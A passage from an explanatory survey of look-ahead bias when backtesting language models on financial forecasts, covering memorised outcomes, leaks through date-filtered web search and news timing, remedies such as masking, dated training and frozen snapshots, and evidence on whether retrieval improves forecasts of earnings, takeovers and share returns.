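The second row shows that a test can easily miss the problem if it measures only the error in the predicted index level. The index rarely moves much in a day, so a model that repeats yesterday's level has a small error without remembering anything. Predicting the direction of the move correctly on four days out of five does show that the model remembers, because no forecaster is that accurate.

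Telling GPT-4o to ignore what it knew about later years did not help. Lopez-Lira and colleagues instructed it to use no information from after 2010 and asked whether US economic growth in a given quarter was above 2.5%. It was right for 97.6% of quarters before 2010 and 98.0% of later ones. For the few quarters after its actual training cutoff, it was right about 40% of the time.

They also argue that a model's answers about its training period can never establish how well it forecasts. A correct answer could come from reasoning or memory, and a wrong one could be a genuine forecasting error or an imitation of what forecasters believed at the time. Their proof assumes that the tester sees only the answers and makes no assumptions about how memory affects them.

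Knowing the outcome matters only in tasks where hindsight could change the answer. Extracting a reported revenue figure from a filing is mostly safe from this problem, although a model may have memorised the figure. Hindsight can change a judgement of sentiment, importance or risk, so the tests of sentiment labelling on old news are more vulnerable than the tests on company filings.

### What models know and what they claim to know

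A tester might try to clean up a backtest by asking the model which outcomes it already knows and removing those questions. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, built a benchmark called FinDendro to check whether this works. It contains 2,226 dated US facts from 1999 to 2026:

- 1,353 monthly economic figures, such as inflation and exchange rates
- 540 month-end share prices of 50 large companies
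- 333 monthly outcomes for the Federal Reserve's interest rate (raised, lowered or unchanged).

The questions use figures as they were first published, with later adjustments for share splits reversed. Each question about a number has four possible answers, spaced about one typical monthly change apart.

Some of these questions are easy to answer without knowing the outcome. For 47% of the numerical facts, the value closest to the previous month's is the right answer, so Qian and colleagues excluded these when measuring knowledge, leaving 1,007. The Federal Reserve left rates unchanged in 78% of months, so the researchers gave the three possible outcomes equal weight when averaging accuracy. A model that always answers "unchanged" therefore scores one third. Guessing on the remaining 1,340 facts scores about (1,007 × 0.25 + 333 × 0.33) / 1,340 = 0.27.

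Each model answered without tools. It first picked a value, and in a second prompt it picked again and had to state whether it knew the value or was guessing. For the last two columns, the model was asked for a prediction, first without a date and then with an instruction to answer as if it were the end of the previous month.

| Model | Correct | Claims to know | Correct when it denies knowing | Claims to know, without and with a past date | Correct, without and with a past date |
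|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76% | 38% | 61% | 39% → 1% | 76% → 75% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54% | 28% | 48% | 37% → 46% | 44% → 43% |
| GPT-4o | 50% | 20% | 34% | 33% → 4% | 43% → 44% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 43% | 48% | 29% | 63% → 0% | 41% → 41% |

GPT-5 answered 76% of the questions correctly but claimed to know only 38% of the values. The two figures are not exactly comparable, because the second covers all 2,226 facts. Telling GPT-5 to answer as of a past date cut the share it claimed to know from 39% to 1% but left its accuracy almost unchanged.

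The 61% in the table understates the problem for a backtest, because it includes facts from after GPT-5's knowledge ended in late 2024. Among the facts that GPT-5 said it did not know, it was right on 75% of those from before the cutoff and 33% of those from after it. It would score 75% on the earlier facts if it had the answer to 63% of them and did no better on the rest than on the later ones (0.63 + 0.37 × 0.33 = 0.75). Removing the questions that GPT-5 says it can answer would therefore leave a test in which it still has the answer to about six in ten.

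One of these facts is Intel's closing price for January 2021, which was $55.51. When asked to recall it, GPT-5 chose the option saying that it did not know and guessed $55.51. When told that the date was 31 December 2020 and asked for a prediction, it again answered that it did not know the outcome and predicted $55.51. Intel had closed that day at $49.82, so a backtest would have recorded a successful forecast of an 11% gain in a month. A single correct answer among four could be luck, but GPT-5 chose the right share price 59% of the time while answering that it knew the price only 5% of the time.

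These denials may be true in the ordinary sense, since someone who is 70% sure of a price might reasonably say "I don't know" and then guess correctly. When GPT-5 did claim to know a value, it was right 95% of the time, which suggests that it makes the claim only when the answer is nearly certain. But even a partly remembered outcome is enough to make a backtest unreliable.

Each model answered each question only once. The controls also remove only the simplest way of guessing well, so a model that extends a trend correctly may seem to remember the outcome.

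### Does memory change the forecast?

A model may know an outcome without using it in a forecast. Gao and colleagues developed a statistical test for whether it does. For each company and date, they ask the model whether the share went up or down, and let it answer "unknown". Their measure of recall is the probability of either definite answer:

recall = P(up) + P(down)

The question contains no news, so a high recall value means that the model associates the company and date with a particular direction of returns. That direction can be wrong, but it did predict actual returns, though only when recall was high.

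They then had Llama-3.3-70B label 91,357 Bloomberg headlines from 2012 to 2023 as good (+1), neutral (0) or bad (−1) for the share. If memory plays no part, a label should predict the next day's return equally well whether recall is high or low. They estimated this relationship, with returns in per cent:

next-day return = 0.141 × label + 0.162 × label × recall + other terms

The other terms control for recall itself and for differences between companies and dates. When recall is 0, a good label predicts a return 0.141 percentage points higher than a neutral label does. When recall is 1, the difference is 0.141 + 0.162 = 0.303 points, more than twice as much. Across all headlines, the average difference is 0.21 points, so roughly a third of it depends on recall.

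This is good evidence of contamination, but the days that a model has memorized best, such as Kodak's, also tend to have large price moves. Good news might be followed by a bigger rise on such days even if the model had memorized nothing, and the main regression does not adjust for this.

Gao and colleagues repeated the test on 7,568 headlines from 2024, after the model's cutoff. Recall fell almost to zero, which confirms that it came from training. The extra effect of recall was no longer statistically significant, but recall varied too little for this result to be informative. The labels still predicted returns, more strongly than before (0.436 points), so memory cannot explain all of the model's success with headlines.

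The effect of memory depends on the task. When Gao and colleagues used earnings call transcripts to forecast companies' investment spending, recall was below 0.2 in 96% of cases and had a smaller effect.

In *FinCutBench*, Li, Wan and colleagues (2026) found that memory made no measurable difference to GPT-5.6 Sol's earnings forecasts. They first asked the model to recall the quarterly earnings per share of 50 large US companies. It was right for 87% of results published in the period its financial knowledge covered well, and 31% of those published later. They then gave it the accounts and company forecasts available before each quarter and asked for a prediction. Its average error roughly doubled for the later results, but so did the error of Qwen2.5-72B, an older model used for comparison, so the later quarters were probably just harder to predict. GPT-5.6 Sol seems to have relied mainly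 on the supplied figures, although a test with 50 companies could miss a small effect of memory.

### Testing after the model's knowledge ends

The simplest remedy is to test only on outcomes from after the model's knowledge ends, but the developer's stated cutoff may not be the right date. Li and colleagues measured this date with 200 multiple-choice questions about financial facts from each month. They looked for the first month in which a model's accuracy had dropped to the lower level where it then stayed. That month was June 2026 for both GPT-6 Astra, which has a stated cutoff of 30 April 2026, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which has a stated cutoff in February 2026. A test that started right after either stated cutoff could have included outcomes the model had already learned.

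Other measurements found that models' knowledge ended before the stated cutoff. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of trading agents, reports a gap of three to six months for six models from 2026. In FinDendro, Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy fell to about chance after mid-2021, although its stated cutoff is December 2023. Yet Gao and colleagues found that the same model gave definite answers about share movements up to 2023. The measured cutoff evidently depends on the questions, so a tester should use questions similar to the planned forecasts and start the test period after the latest plausible cutoff.

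This remedy leaves only a short test period. If GPT-6 Astra's knowledge ended in June 2026, only about five months of clean data existed by early December. The typical error in a Sharpe ratio is about 1 with one year of data and about 1 / √(5/12) = 1.5 with five months, which is enough to make a worthless strategy look excellent. By the time several years of data are available, the firm will probably have replaced the model.

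A few months of results are weak evidence, as Li and colleagues' own test of stock rankings shows. They compared four models' rank correlations with that of an older model, Qwen2.5-72B. In the US, the four models' scores relative to Qwen's fell by an average of 0.33 after their knowledge cutoffs. If they had lost only the benefit of memory, they should have ended up about level with Qwen. Instead they scored 0.22 to 0.33 below it. For three of the four, the later period was only three months long, so Qwen may have been lucky in those months.

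### Hiding names and adjusting the output

Testers can keep using older data if they mask it by hiding names, dates and other identifying details. But a model can often still work out which company a text describes. Lopez-Lira and colleagues removed the names, numbers, places and dates from an earnings call by the furniture maker Ethan Allen. GPT-4o still identified the company and the period, the first quarter of 2018, from the remaining text, which mentioned production delays, a retail division and design centres. It also identified the company in every masked call by Apple, Meta and Microsoft.

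Masking has failed if the model identifies the company, and it may have failed even if the model doesn't, because clues about the industry or the economy could be enough for it to recall part of the outcome. Removing more details makes recall harder but also removes information that a forecaster needs. Retrieval makes masking more difficult because the system needs the company's name to search, and every extra passage can contain another clue.

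Another approach leaves the prompt alone and changes the model's output. Merchant and Levy (2025), in *A Fast and Effective Solution to the Problem of Look-ahead Bias*, use two small helper models. They train one on the information to forget and the other on information to keep. At each step, the program adjusts the large model's score for every possible next token:

adjusted score = large model's score + α × (keep model's score − forget model's score)

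The number α sets the strength of the adjustment. Suppose a backtest uses the large model to predict which company a firm will buy, but the model has memorized that the firm bought company A. The model gives A a score of 5 and B, a plausible alternative, a score of 4. The forget model, trained on news of the deal, gives A a 3 and B a 1, while the keep model gives both a 1. With α = 1, A's score becomes 5 + (1 − 3) = 3 and B's stays at 4. If these are the only two options, the probability of A falls from 73% to 27%.

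Adding two helper models of 4 billion parameters each to a 27-billion-parameter model takes about 30% more computing per answer, far less than training a new large model. In Merchant and Levy's tests, this substantially reduced the model's recall of selected mergers. It also changed which airline shares the model picked when they set it to forget information in reports from 2014 to 2016 and keep information in reports from 2022 to 2024. The airline test therefore removed older knowledge, while a backtest requires removing knowledge of later events.

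The method also requires a tester to collect examples of what the model should forget, and it can fail when the helper models are set up for a different answer format. The method uses the large model's scores for all tokens, which commercial services generally do not provide in full. Lopez-Lira and colleagues' objection also applies, because a model that no longer states an outcome may still be using it.

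### Training on dated text

The most reliable way to keep later outcomes out of a model's parameters is to train it only on text from before the forecast date. In *DATEDGPT*, Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained twelve models with 1.3 billion parameters each, one for every yearly cutoff from 2013 to 2024. They selected web pages by the date an archive collected them, so no page could have been written after the cutoff. For the second stage of training, a newer model turned these pages into questions and answers. They allowed it to use only words from the page and common connecting words, to keep out its later knowledge.

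The study tested the models on 61,290 cases of company news from 2014 to 2024, always using the model whose training text ended the year before the news appeared. The table shows how much the next day's return rose when a model's label rose by one standard deviation.

| Model | Parameters | Strict yearly cutoff | Rise in next-day return |
|---|---|---|---|
| DatedGPT | 1.3 billion | Yes | 0.283 points |
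| PIT-4B | 4 billion | Yes | 0.296 points |
| ChronoGPT | 1.55 billion | Yes | 0.058 points |
| Gemma 3 | 4 billion | No | 0.261 points |
| Llama 3.2 | 3 billion | No | 0.295 points |
| Llama 2 | 7 billion | No | 0.353 points |

DatedGPT and PIT-4B did about as well as two of the ordinary small models, even though they could not have known the outcomes. This is strong evidence that a model can extract some information about the next day's returns from headlines without hindsight. ChronoGPT's weak result shows that a strict cutoff does not guarantee a useful model. Training details also matter, since a version of PIT-4B trained further to follow instructions reached only 0.059 points.

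Yan and colleagues also ran the 2024 version of DatedGPT on all the headlines, including those from before its cutoff. The effect rose by about a sixth, from 0.283 to 0.330 points. They also report a "lookahead premium" of 0.264 points, much larger than this 0.047-point rise, which measures how well the differences between the two versions' labels predict returns. But a second set of labels can add information just because two imperfect models make different mistakes. Comparing two versions whose training data both end before the headlines would show how much of the premium comes from this.

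These results do not show how much large models rely on memory. The ordinary models in the table were small, and small models store fewer facts, so they could recall less about later events. In FinDendro, Qwen3-8B answered 36% of the questions correctly and GPT-5 answered 76%. A large model may gain much more from memory in a backtest, but it may also reason better about news that was not in its training data.

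Dated models are not yet good enough to separate these two effects. DatedGPT scores about 24% on MMLU, a four-option test of academic knowledge where guessing scores 25%, so it could hardly plan searches or compare company filings. Each version took about 2,000 hours of computing on a single A100 chip. A frontier model needs far more computing and trillions of tokens of text, much of which developers have collected only recently. The best evidence here of a larger model forecasting without remembering the outcome is Llama-3.3-70B's result on 2024 headlines, which covers one year and did not involve retrieval.

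## Can retrieved documents reveal the future?

Retrieved documents can reveal the future, because a search run today for documents from before a past date often returns pages with later information, sometimes including the answer. A model can therefore score well in a backtest even if it remembers nothing about the period. *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* (Chai, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Yahoo Finance's page of Apple's past share prices. Search engines give the page an old date, so it passes a date filter, but its table includes later prices. A model asked to forecast Apple's highest price on a past day may find that price in the table.

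Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026), in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, separated leaks through search from leaks through the model's memory by using 827 questions whose outcomes came after the training cutoffs of all three models they tested. They split each model's explanation into single claims, estimated how much each claim moved the forecast, and counted a claim as leaked if nobody could have known it at the forecast date. Leaked claims had at most 0.6% of the total influence on the forecasts without search, and between 16.7% and 18.5% with date-filtered search.

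Whether information counts as a leak depends on when it became public, not when the event happened. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) includes a question asked on 1 July 2026 about UK economic growth in the second quarter. The quarter was over, but the first official estimate didn't come out until 13 August, so answering still required a forecast. Similarly, a company's quarterly earnings still have to be forecast between the end of the quarter and the announcement.

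### What date filters let through

El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, audited the date filters of Google and DuckDuckGo. They took settled questions from the forecasting site Metaculus and limited their searches to pages from before each question opened. A language model wrote 10 to 20 queries per question, which led to about 100 pages. The model gpt-oss-120b then rated how much each page revealed from after the question opened, on a scale from 0 (nothing relevant) to 4 (the answer).

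| | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 393 | 389 |
| Pages checked | 38,879 | 34,454 |
| Pages with any later information | 33.2% | 34.5% |
| Questions with a page rated 3 or 4 (strong evidence or the answer) | 71.0% | 81.2% |
| Questions with a page rated 4 (the answer) | 41.0% | 54.8% |

The ratings are fairly reliable. On 134 pages that people also rated, the model's ratings matched theirs 76% of the time, and most disagreements were between neighbouring ratings. However, a question counts in the last two rows if even one of about 100 pages revealed something about the answer. A system that reads five pages per question would find the answer less often.

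Older pages have had more time to pick up later information. About 46% of pages found through Google contained later information for questions from 2021 and 2022, compared with 27% for questions from 2025. But searches can also reveal the outcomes of recent questions. In *ForecastGym*, Tao, Li and Fan (2026) used 60 questions from September 2026 from prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. They repeated their searches that autumn, once the outcomes were known. The date-filtered results effectively revealed the outcome for 43% of questions with the search service Serper, 60% with Tavily and 92% with Exa.

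Exa did so badly partly because its filter let through undated pages, which made up 61% of its results. The leak percentages are slightly too high, because the model used to detect leaks also flagged 10% of the questions when given results recorded before the outcome. Most of those cases were false alarms or facts that were already public.

### How later information gets in

El Lahib and colleagues found four main ways that retrieved documents can reveal the future. The first is that someone updates a page after it is published. One question from November 2021 was whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024. Google returned a launch database first published in 2017, but its owners had kept adding launches through 2023.

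The text around an article can also change while the article stays the same. For the missile question, Google also returned a 2016 article whose page listed related articles, including one that reported a launch in December 2023.

A retrieved document can reveal an answer by what it omits. For a question from October 2021 about whether the US and Iran would go to war by 2024, the search returned a CNN timeline of the conflict up to 2025. The timeline mentioned no war, so a reader could infer that there had been none. Similarly, a complete list of a company's acquisitions could reveal that a planned deal had fallen through.

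Finally, a page can show the wrong date. One page was labeled as last updated in 2020 but mentioned that Finland had joined NATO in 2023, which answered a 2021 question about whether NATO would gain a member. A program that double-checks the date printed on the page would miss this leak too.

Search results can hint at later events even when every page is unchanged and correctly dated, because today's search engine ranks them. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, searched for "wuhan" with results limited to before December 2018. Pages about the city's Institute of Virology ranked high, although it became widely known only during the Covid-19 pandemic. A search for promising drug makers in 2019 might likewise favour the companies that later made Covid vaccines.

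The choice of questions can leak answers even if the model doesn't search. Testers normally use questions whose answers are already known. If a test run in 2026 includes the question "Will this company go bankrupt before 2030?", the answer must be yes, because a no could not be confirmed until 2030. Paleka and colleagues found this flaw in at least 3.8% of the questions in one earlier study.

### How much leaks improve the score

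El Lahib and colleagues then had gpt-oss-120b make forecasts from different groups of the pages Google had returned. They used 93 yes-or-no questions from 2025, after the model's training cutoff. For each question, at least one page had revealed the answer.

| Pages given to the model | Average number of pages | Mean Brier score | Median Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.244 | 0.090 |
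| No later information | 73.5 | 0.242 | 0.102 |
| Strong evidence or the answer | 4.8 | 0.108 | 0.014 |
| Only pages with the answer | 2.6 | 0.129 | 0.014 |

Strongly leaking pages cut the mean score by more than half, while clean pages made almost no difference. Clean retrieval may still be useful, however. The 93 questions were chosen only because a search had revealed their answers, so they may not be typical. The clean group also excludes every page with relevant later information, even if its original version would have been useful. The missile database, for example, would have helped a forecaster in 2021, but a test like this has to exclude it because it now contains later entries. The model therefore received only the pages left after filtering a present-day search, rather than those a search at the time would have found.

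The sample is also small. The median scores are far below the means, so a minority of badly wrong forecasts strongly affects the average and could hide a modest benefit.

Tests with better controls do find a benefit from retrieval. Tao and colleagues recorded search results while the forecasting questions were still open. These results improved Gemini 3.8 Flash's score from 0.300 to 0.218 and GPT-5.6 Terra's from 0.260 to 0.217. In *Hindcast*, searching old Reddit posts improved the scores of eight of nine open models, at best from 0.234 to 0.179. But that test favours retrieval because it includes only questions for which the archive held strong evidence.

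Leaks can still make a model look far better than it is. On the 60 repeated questions, Gemini scored 0.224 with search results recorded before the outcome and 0.080 with results Exa retrieved afterwards using its date filter (lower is better). Market prices scored 0.176 on the full set of 144 settled questions. A backtest using Exa's filter would have made Gemini look much better than the market, when it was actually worse.

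### News that comes out after the price

Financial systems that search a dated archive of news and filings avoid many of these problems. But even a correctly dated archive can reveal the future if the test ignores the time of day. Wang shows this with a simple trading rule that uses no language model. The rule buys a share for one day after a headline reports that the company beat estimates or raised its forecast. After a miss or a lowered forecast, it bets against the share.

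Matching news to prices by calendar date can let future information into a test, as it can with company filings. Suppose a share closes at $100 at 16:00, and a bad earnings report at 16:05 brings it down to $91 by the next day's close. A test that matches the report to the first day's close would let a trading rule bet against the share at $100, before the report was out, and record a 9% gain.

Wang ran the rule on data from 2026 in two ways. The table gives the average return per trade in basis points (hundredths of a percentage point). The last row is calculated from the other two, assuming one trade per headline.

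| Trades | Matched by date, traded at that day's close | Matched by minute, traded at the next open |
|---|---|---|
| All (444 and 458 trades) | +32.0 | −6.7 |
| On the 178 headlines from after the close | +103.0 | −8.3 |
| On all other headlines | −15.5 | −5.7 |

The rule appeared to make $32 per $10,000 trade but would actually have lost $6.70. All of the apparent profit came from the 178 headlines that nobody could have read before the close.

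This mistake affects some kinds of news much more than others. In Wang's data, 39% of headlines with new facts about earnings came out after the close, compared with 1% of those about analysts' ratings. After bad earnings news, shares did 0.79% worse than the market over the next day when Wang matched the news by date, but only 0.08% worse when he matched it by minute and measured from the next open.

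The inflated profit depends on trading at the old price as well as seeing the news early. Wang also gave trading agents the evening's headlines before their decisions but made them trade at the next morning's price. Their returns did not measurably improve, because the price already reflected the news by then.

### Filtering by content

One remedy is to have a language model read each search result and remove any that contain later information. Chai and colleagues built such a filter, and it lowered the scores of five models by 25 to 37 points out of 100 on 61 questions. Most of this drop probably comes from blocked leaks, but some may come from lost evidence. The filter is given the real answer and removes anything that strongly implies it, which can include early articles containing correct predictions.

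Filtering can also overstate a forecaster's accuracy. Paleka and colleagues note that an article may have pointed to the wrong outcome before its publisher updated it. The original version would have misled a forecaster at the time, but the filter removes the updated version, so the tested model never receives the misleading evidence.

*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) used a second language model to check the leak filter's decisions on 2,272 search results. The filter removed 320 of 341 leaks, but also 577 clean results. Only 1.5% of the results it kept were leaks, yet these affected 14 of the 76 questions that used web search. *OracleProto* (2026) reports a similar rate, 1.37% of 10,000 filtered results, and people confirmed all of those leaks. If each page has a 1.5% chance of leaking, independently of the others, a forecast that uses 20 pages has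 a 1 − 0.985<sup>20</sup> = 26% chance of including at least one leak.

Checking the model's reasoning as well as its sources can reduce the effect of leaked future information. When Zhang and colleagues had a program check each claim and discard those that relied on later information, leaked claims' share of the influence on the model's predictions fell from about 17% to between 2.7% and 4.2%. In *LEAF* (2026), checking publication dates reduced the number of cases with future information from 43 to 8 out of 500.

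Leaving a gap between the forecast date and the outcome also makes leaks easier to catch. *Distilling Temporal Search and Reasoning* (2026) reports that a filter was noticeably less reliable when both fell on the same day, but worked consistently when they were at least three days apart. A gap that long is practical when forecasting a takeover that takes months to close, but not when forecasting the next day's return.

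### Searching a frozen copy of the web

A frozen snapshot stores pages as they stood on a past date, so later updates cannot change them. *OWE-Bench* (2026) compares searching snapshots with filtering pages by publication date, using 150 settled questions from the prediction market Polymarket. A model that searched snapshots scored about the same as the market price. With only the date filter, it beat the market by 0.052 in Brier score, probably mostly because of leaked later information.

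Snapshots preserve the earlier content of pages, but later events may still affect how search ranks them. In the same study, snapshot search slightly favoured research papers and software packages that became prominent later, about as much as live search did. Paleka and colleagues suggest ranking pages with an older embedding model or simple word matching, neither of which has learned from later events, though this could make the search results worse.

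### Planting leaks to test the test

Wang's benchmark releases each headline at the minute it came out, but a coding error could still let later information through. To check for this, Wang picks a cut-off day in a finished run, replaces all later prices and headlines with random ones, and replays the run using the model's recorded answers. If anything the model saw up to the cut-off day changes, later information must have reached it.

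To find out whether this check works, Wang deliberately added four kinds of leak to 12 recorded runs, making 48 cases:

- news matched by calendar date
- the next day's return included in the prompt
- headlines shown four hours early
- some headlines dated three days early.

The original check used cut-off days at fixed points in each period and missed 12 of the 48 leaks, all 12 in the 2026 runs. The agents decided only every fifth trading day, and none of the cut-off days in 2026 was a decision day. Suppose an agent decides on Monday and wrongly sees Monday evening's news. With a cut-off on Wednesday, the check leaves that news unchanged and misses the leak, but with a cut-off at Monday's close, it replaces the news and finds the leak. When Wang moved the cut-off days to decision days, the check caught all 48 leaks and raised no false alarms on the unaltered program.

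This is strong evidence that the check finds these kinds of coding errors, although Wang tested it on only one benchmark. The check would miss a headline whose time was already wrong in the source data, because that time determines what the check replaces. It also cannot detect outcomes the model memorized in training.

### Forecasting before the outcome

The safest test is to collect forecasts before the outcome occurs, as Chen and Pu did with their daily ratings of US companies. This prevents even the search engine's ranking from reflecting the result. However, testers have to wait for the outcomes and cannot rerun the test on a newer model.

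To avoid part of this problem, Tao and colleagues queried four search services every two days on 150 open questions and saved the results. Once the outcomes were known, they gave the saved results to different models. Saving the results preserves both the pages and the search engine's selection of them. All the models they ranked were released before the questions opened, so none could have learned the answers in training.

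However, the models can read only what the original queries found, so a test of an agent that chooses its own searches still has to run live. The first set of questions also covers only two weeks, so it provides little evidence of how the models would do in other market conditions.

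## Does retrieval improve forecasts of returns, earnings and deals?

Retrieval improves forecasts most when the answer depends on recent facts about one company or deal, such as the company's latest accounts or the terms of a takeover. It improves forecasts of share returns only slightly, and in one recent test a simple price rule did better than leading language models with search tools.

Lopez-Lira and Tang (2023) started much of this research with *Can ChatGPT Forecast Stock Price Movements?* They asked ChatGPT whether headlines published after its training cutoff were good or bad for a company's shares, and its answers helped predict the next day's return. The model judged each headline without retrieving other documents, so the study doesn't show whether retrieval would improve the forecasts. Many later studies don't show this either, because they compare retrieval methods with each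 other but not with a model that doesn't use retrieval.

### Company results

In *FinDeepForecast*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2026) questioned 13 systems every week for ten weeks from 27 October 2025. The questions were about results and events still in the future, so no model could have learned the answers in training. Five models answered both with and without web search, which allowed a direct comparison. To count as correct, a forecast of an amount such as revenue had to be within 5% of the outcome, and a forecast of a ratio within 1%. For example, if a company's profit margin turned out to be 12%, the forecast had to be between 11.88% and 12.12%.

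| Model | Company figures, no search | Company figures, search | Yes-or-no company events, no search | Yes-or-no company events, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 6.8% | 22.8% | 68.4% | 78.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.5% | 23.3% | 73.3% | 78.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8.4% | 20.7% | 66.8% | 79.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 6.9% | 13.4% | 61.9% | 76.9% |
| Grok 4 | 11.5% | 15.1% | 73.7% | 74.5% |

Search more than tripled GPT-5's accuracy in forecasting company figures. Much of the gain may come simply from finding the company's results for the last few quarters, which a model without search lacks. A formula that took the figure from the same quarter of the previous year and added recent growth might do as well, but the main comparison includes no such formula. The scores for events are also hard to interpret without a simple baseline. If the answer was "no" 75% of the time, a program that always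 answered "no" would match most of these models.

Longer searches don't reliably help. The best specialised research agent in this test got 26.7% of the company figures right, slightly more than any ordinary model with search. But *Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026) reports that some ordinary models with web search forecast revenue and earnings per share slightly more accurately than research agents.

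Professional analysts are harder to beat. In a study of 45,964 quarterly reports, Wang and colleagues gave 13 models a report, some figures about the company and a summary of analysts' forecasts, then asked for the next quarter's earnings per share. The models didn't have to find this information themselves, so the study tests only how well they use it. The strongest models beat the median analyst in only 40% to 43% of cases, even though most of the reports, which date from 2001 to 2024, came out before the models' training cutoffs.

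Wang and colleagues then told the models to start from the analysts' average forecast and adjust it. The share of forecasts within the analysts' range rose from 41.1% to 59.5%, but the average error also rose. They give the increase as 10.798 without a unit, so its size is hard to judge. The models beat the median analyst about as often as before, which suggests that large misses on a minority of forecasts caused the increase.

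### Takeovers

After a company announces a takeover, the target's shares usually trade somewhat below the offer price because the deal might fail. Investors in merger arbitrage buy these shares to earn the difference if the deal closes. The share price implies a probability of success:

probability = (current price − price if the deal fails) / (offer price − price if the deal fails)

If the offer is $50, the shares trade at $47 and they would fall to $35 without a deal, the implied probability that the deal closes is (47 − 35) / (50 − 35) = 80%. This result is approximate because the $35 price is an estimate.

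Jajal, Mucha and colleagues (2026), in *Global Merger-Arbitrage Forecasting with Language Models*, tested whether a retrieval system could improve on this. Twelve research agents search filings, company transcripts, shareholder records and expert commentary from before the forecast date. Each agent covers one topic, such as financing or regulatory risk. A version of GPT-4o trained on past deals then uses their notes to estimate the probability of each outcome.

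The test covers 404 deals announced between February and December 2025, after every model's training cutoff. About 86% ended well for the target's shareholders, because either the deal closed or a higher bid emerged. Jajal and colleagues use a version of the Brier score that gives good and bad outcomes half the total weight each. The score is the sum of a calibration error and an error in separating good deals from bad ones (small differences between the score and the sum are due to rounding and the method of calculation).

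| Forecast | Balanced Brier score | Calibration error | Separation error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market price, recalibrated | 0.199 | 0.016 | 0.183 |
| XGBoost | 0.186 | 0.035 | 0.153 |
| GPT-4o without training on deals | 0.201 | 0.089 | 0.111 |
| GPT-4o trained on deals | 0.151 | 0.039 | 0.112 |

XGBoost, a standard statistical method that combines many small decision trees, used the market's probability and 26 facts about each deal. Even without special training, GPT-4o separated good deals from bad ones better than XGBoost, but its probabilities were poorly calibrated. Training it on past deals fixed most of the miscalibration. A simple statistical correction to the untrained model's probabilities only brought its score level with XGBoost's, at 0.186.

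This is the strongest evidence in this section that a language model can improve on both the market and an ordinary statistical model. But about 58 deals with bad outcomes carry half the weight, so a few unusual failures could change the scores noticeably. The balanced score also favours forecasts that exaggerate the risk of failure. Always answering 86%, the actual success rate, would score 0.38, which is worse than the 0.25 for always answering 50%. The main results include only these weighted scores, so an investor can't tell how well the probabilities would match the success rate of ordinary deals.

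Retrieval accounts for only part of the overall gain. When the system had only a short card with the basic terms of the deal, it scored 0.172, worse than the 0.151 it scored with full retrieval. The card also comes from retrieved documents, so this compares full retrieval with weaker retrieval. Adding only the notes on share ownership to the card improved the score to 0.158. Adding only the notes on similar past mergers gave 0.175, no better than the card alone.

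Training mattered at least as much. For each past deal, a second model that was given the outcome wrote an example report. It used only evidence from before the forecast date, though it selected the evidence that had turned out to be important. Without this guidance, the score worsened to 0.183. But most of the system's largest errors came from missing information. Jajal and colleagues had turned off web search to prevent leaks, so a live version with it might do better.

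### Share returns after a quarterly report

Wang and colleagues also had the 13 models score each quarterly report from −1 to +1 according to how they expected the share to perform against the market. They tested the models with different additions to the report's text, including rankings of the company's revenue, profit, debt and other figures against those of companies reporting on the same day, and a summary of analysts' forecasts. The table averages the published rank correlations of all 13 models.

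| Information supplied | Return on the filing day | Return on the next day |
|---|---|---|
| Report text | 0.050 | 0.019 |
| Company rankings | 0.055 | 0.028 |
| Text and analysts' forecasts | 0.049 | 0.020 |
| Text and rankings | 0.057 | 0.027 |
| Text, rankings and analysts' forecasts | 0.057 | 0.027 |

Comparing the models date by date, Wang and colleagues found that adding the rankings to the text raised rank correlation by 0.0089 on the filing day and by 0.0098 the next day. Analysts' forecasts added almost nothing. A gain of 0.009 is tiny for a single choice, since a model picking the better of two shares would be right about 0.3 more times in 100.

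The next-day column is the better test of forecasting, because the filing day's return can include hours before the report came out. For the next day, the rankings alone did slightly better on average than the rankings and text together. Most models therefore gained little from thousands of words of management commentary once they had the figures. Qwen3-8B was an exception, scoring 0.028 with the rankings alone and 0.057 with the text added.

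The models may have memorized some of these returns, so Wang and colleagues repeated the test with names, tickers and dates hidden. They also gave Qwen3-32B each report paired with another company's rankings.

| Information given to Qwen3-32B | Return on the filing day | Return on the next day |
|---|---|---|
| Text and rankings, names shown | 0.076 | 0.039 |
| Text and rankings, names hidden | 0.072 | 0.028 |
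| Text only, names hidden | 0.062 | 0.021 |
| Text and another company's rankings, names hidden | 0.049 | 0.011 |

Hiding the names lowered the next-day correlation by 29%. Memory could explain part of this fall, and perhaps some of the correlation that remained.

The correct rankings beat the wrong ones by a clear margin, so the model used them as information about the particular company. But the wrong rankings hurt more than the correct ones helped. On the next day, the correct rankings raised the text-only result by 0.007 and the wrong ones lowered it by 0.009. A system that sometimes retrieves figures for the wrong company could easily lose the whole benefit.

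### Learning which sources help

The retrieval system by Zhao and Welsch tracks how earlier forecasts turned out in a source memory, with a separate record for each combination of source (news or filings), type of event and forecast period. When the outcome of a forecast is known, the program adds to *a* if the forecast was right and to *b* if it was wrong, but only for the sources that the reader cited. It then calculates:

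usefulness = (a + 1) / (a + b + 2)

adjustment = 0.30 × (a + b) / (a + b + 30) × (usefulness − 0.5)

Suppose the reader cites a filing and correctly predicts that a share will beat the market the day after an earnings story. Because 18.4% of one-day outcomes in 2020 were positive, the program gives this success a weight of 1 / (3 × 0.184) = 1.81. A correct neutral forecast would get a weight of 0.52, because 63.7% of outcomes were neutral. This weighting keeps the many easy neutral cases from dominating the record.

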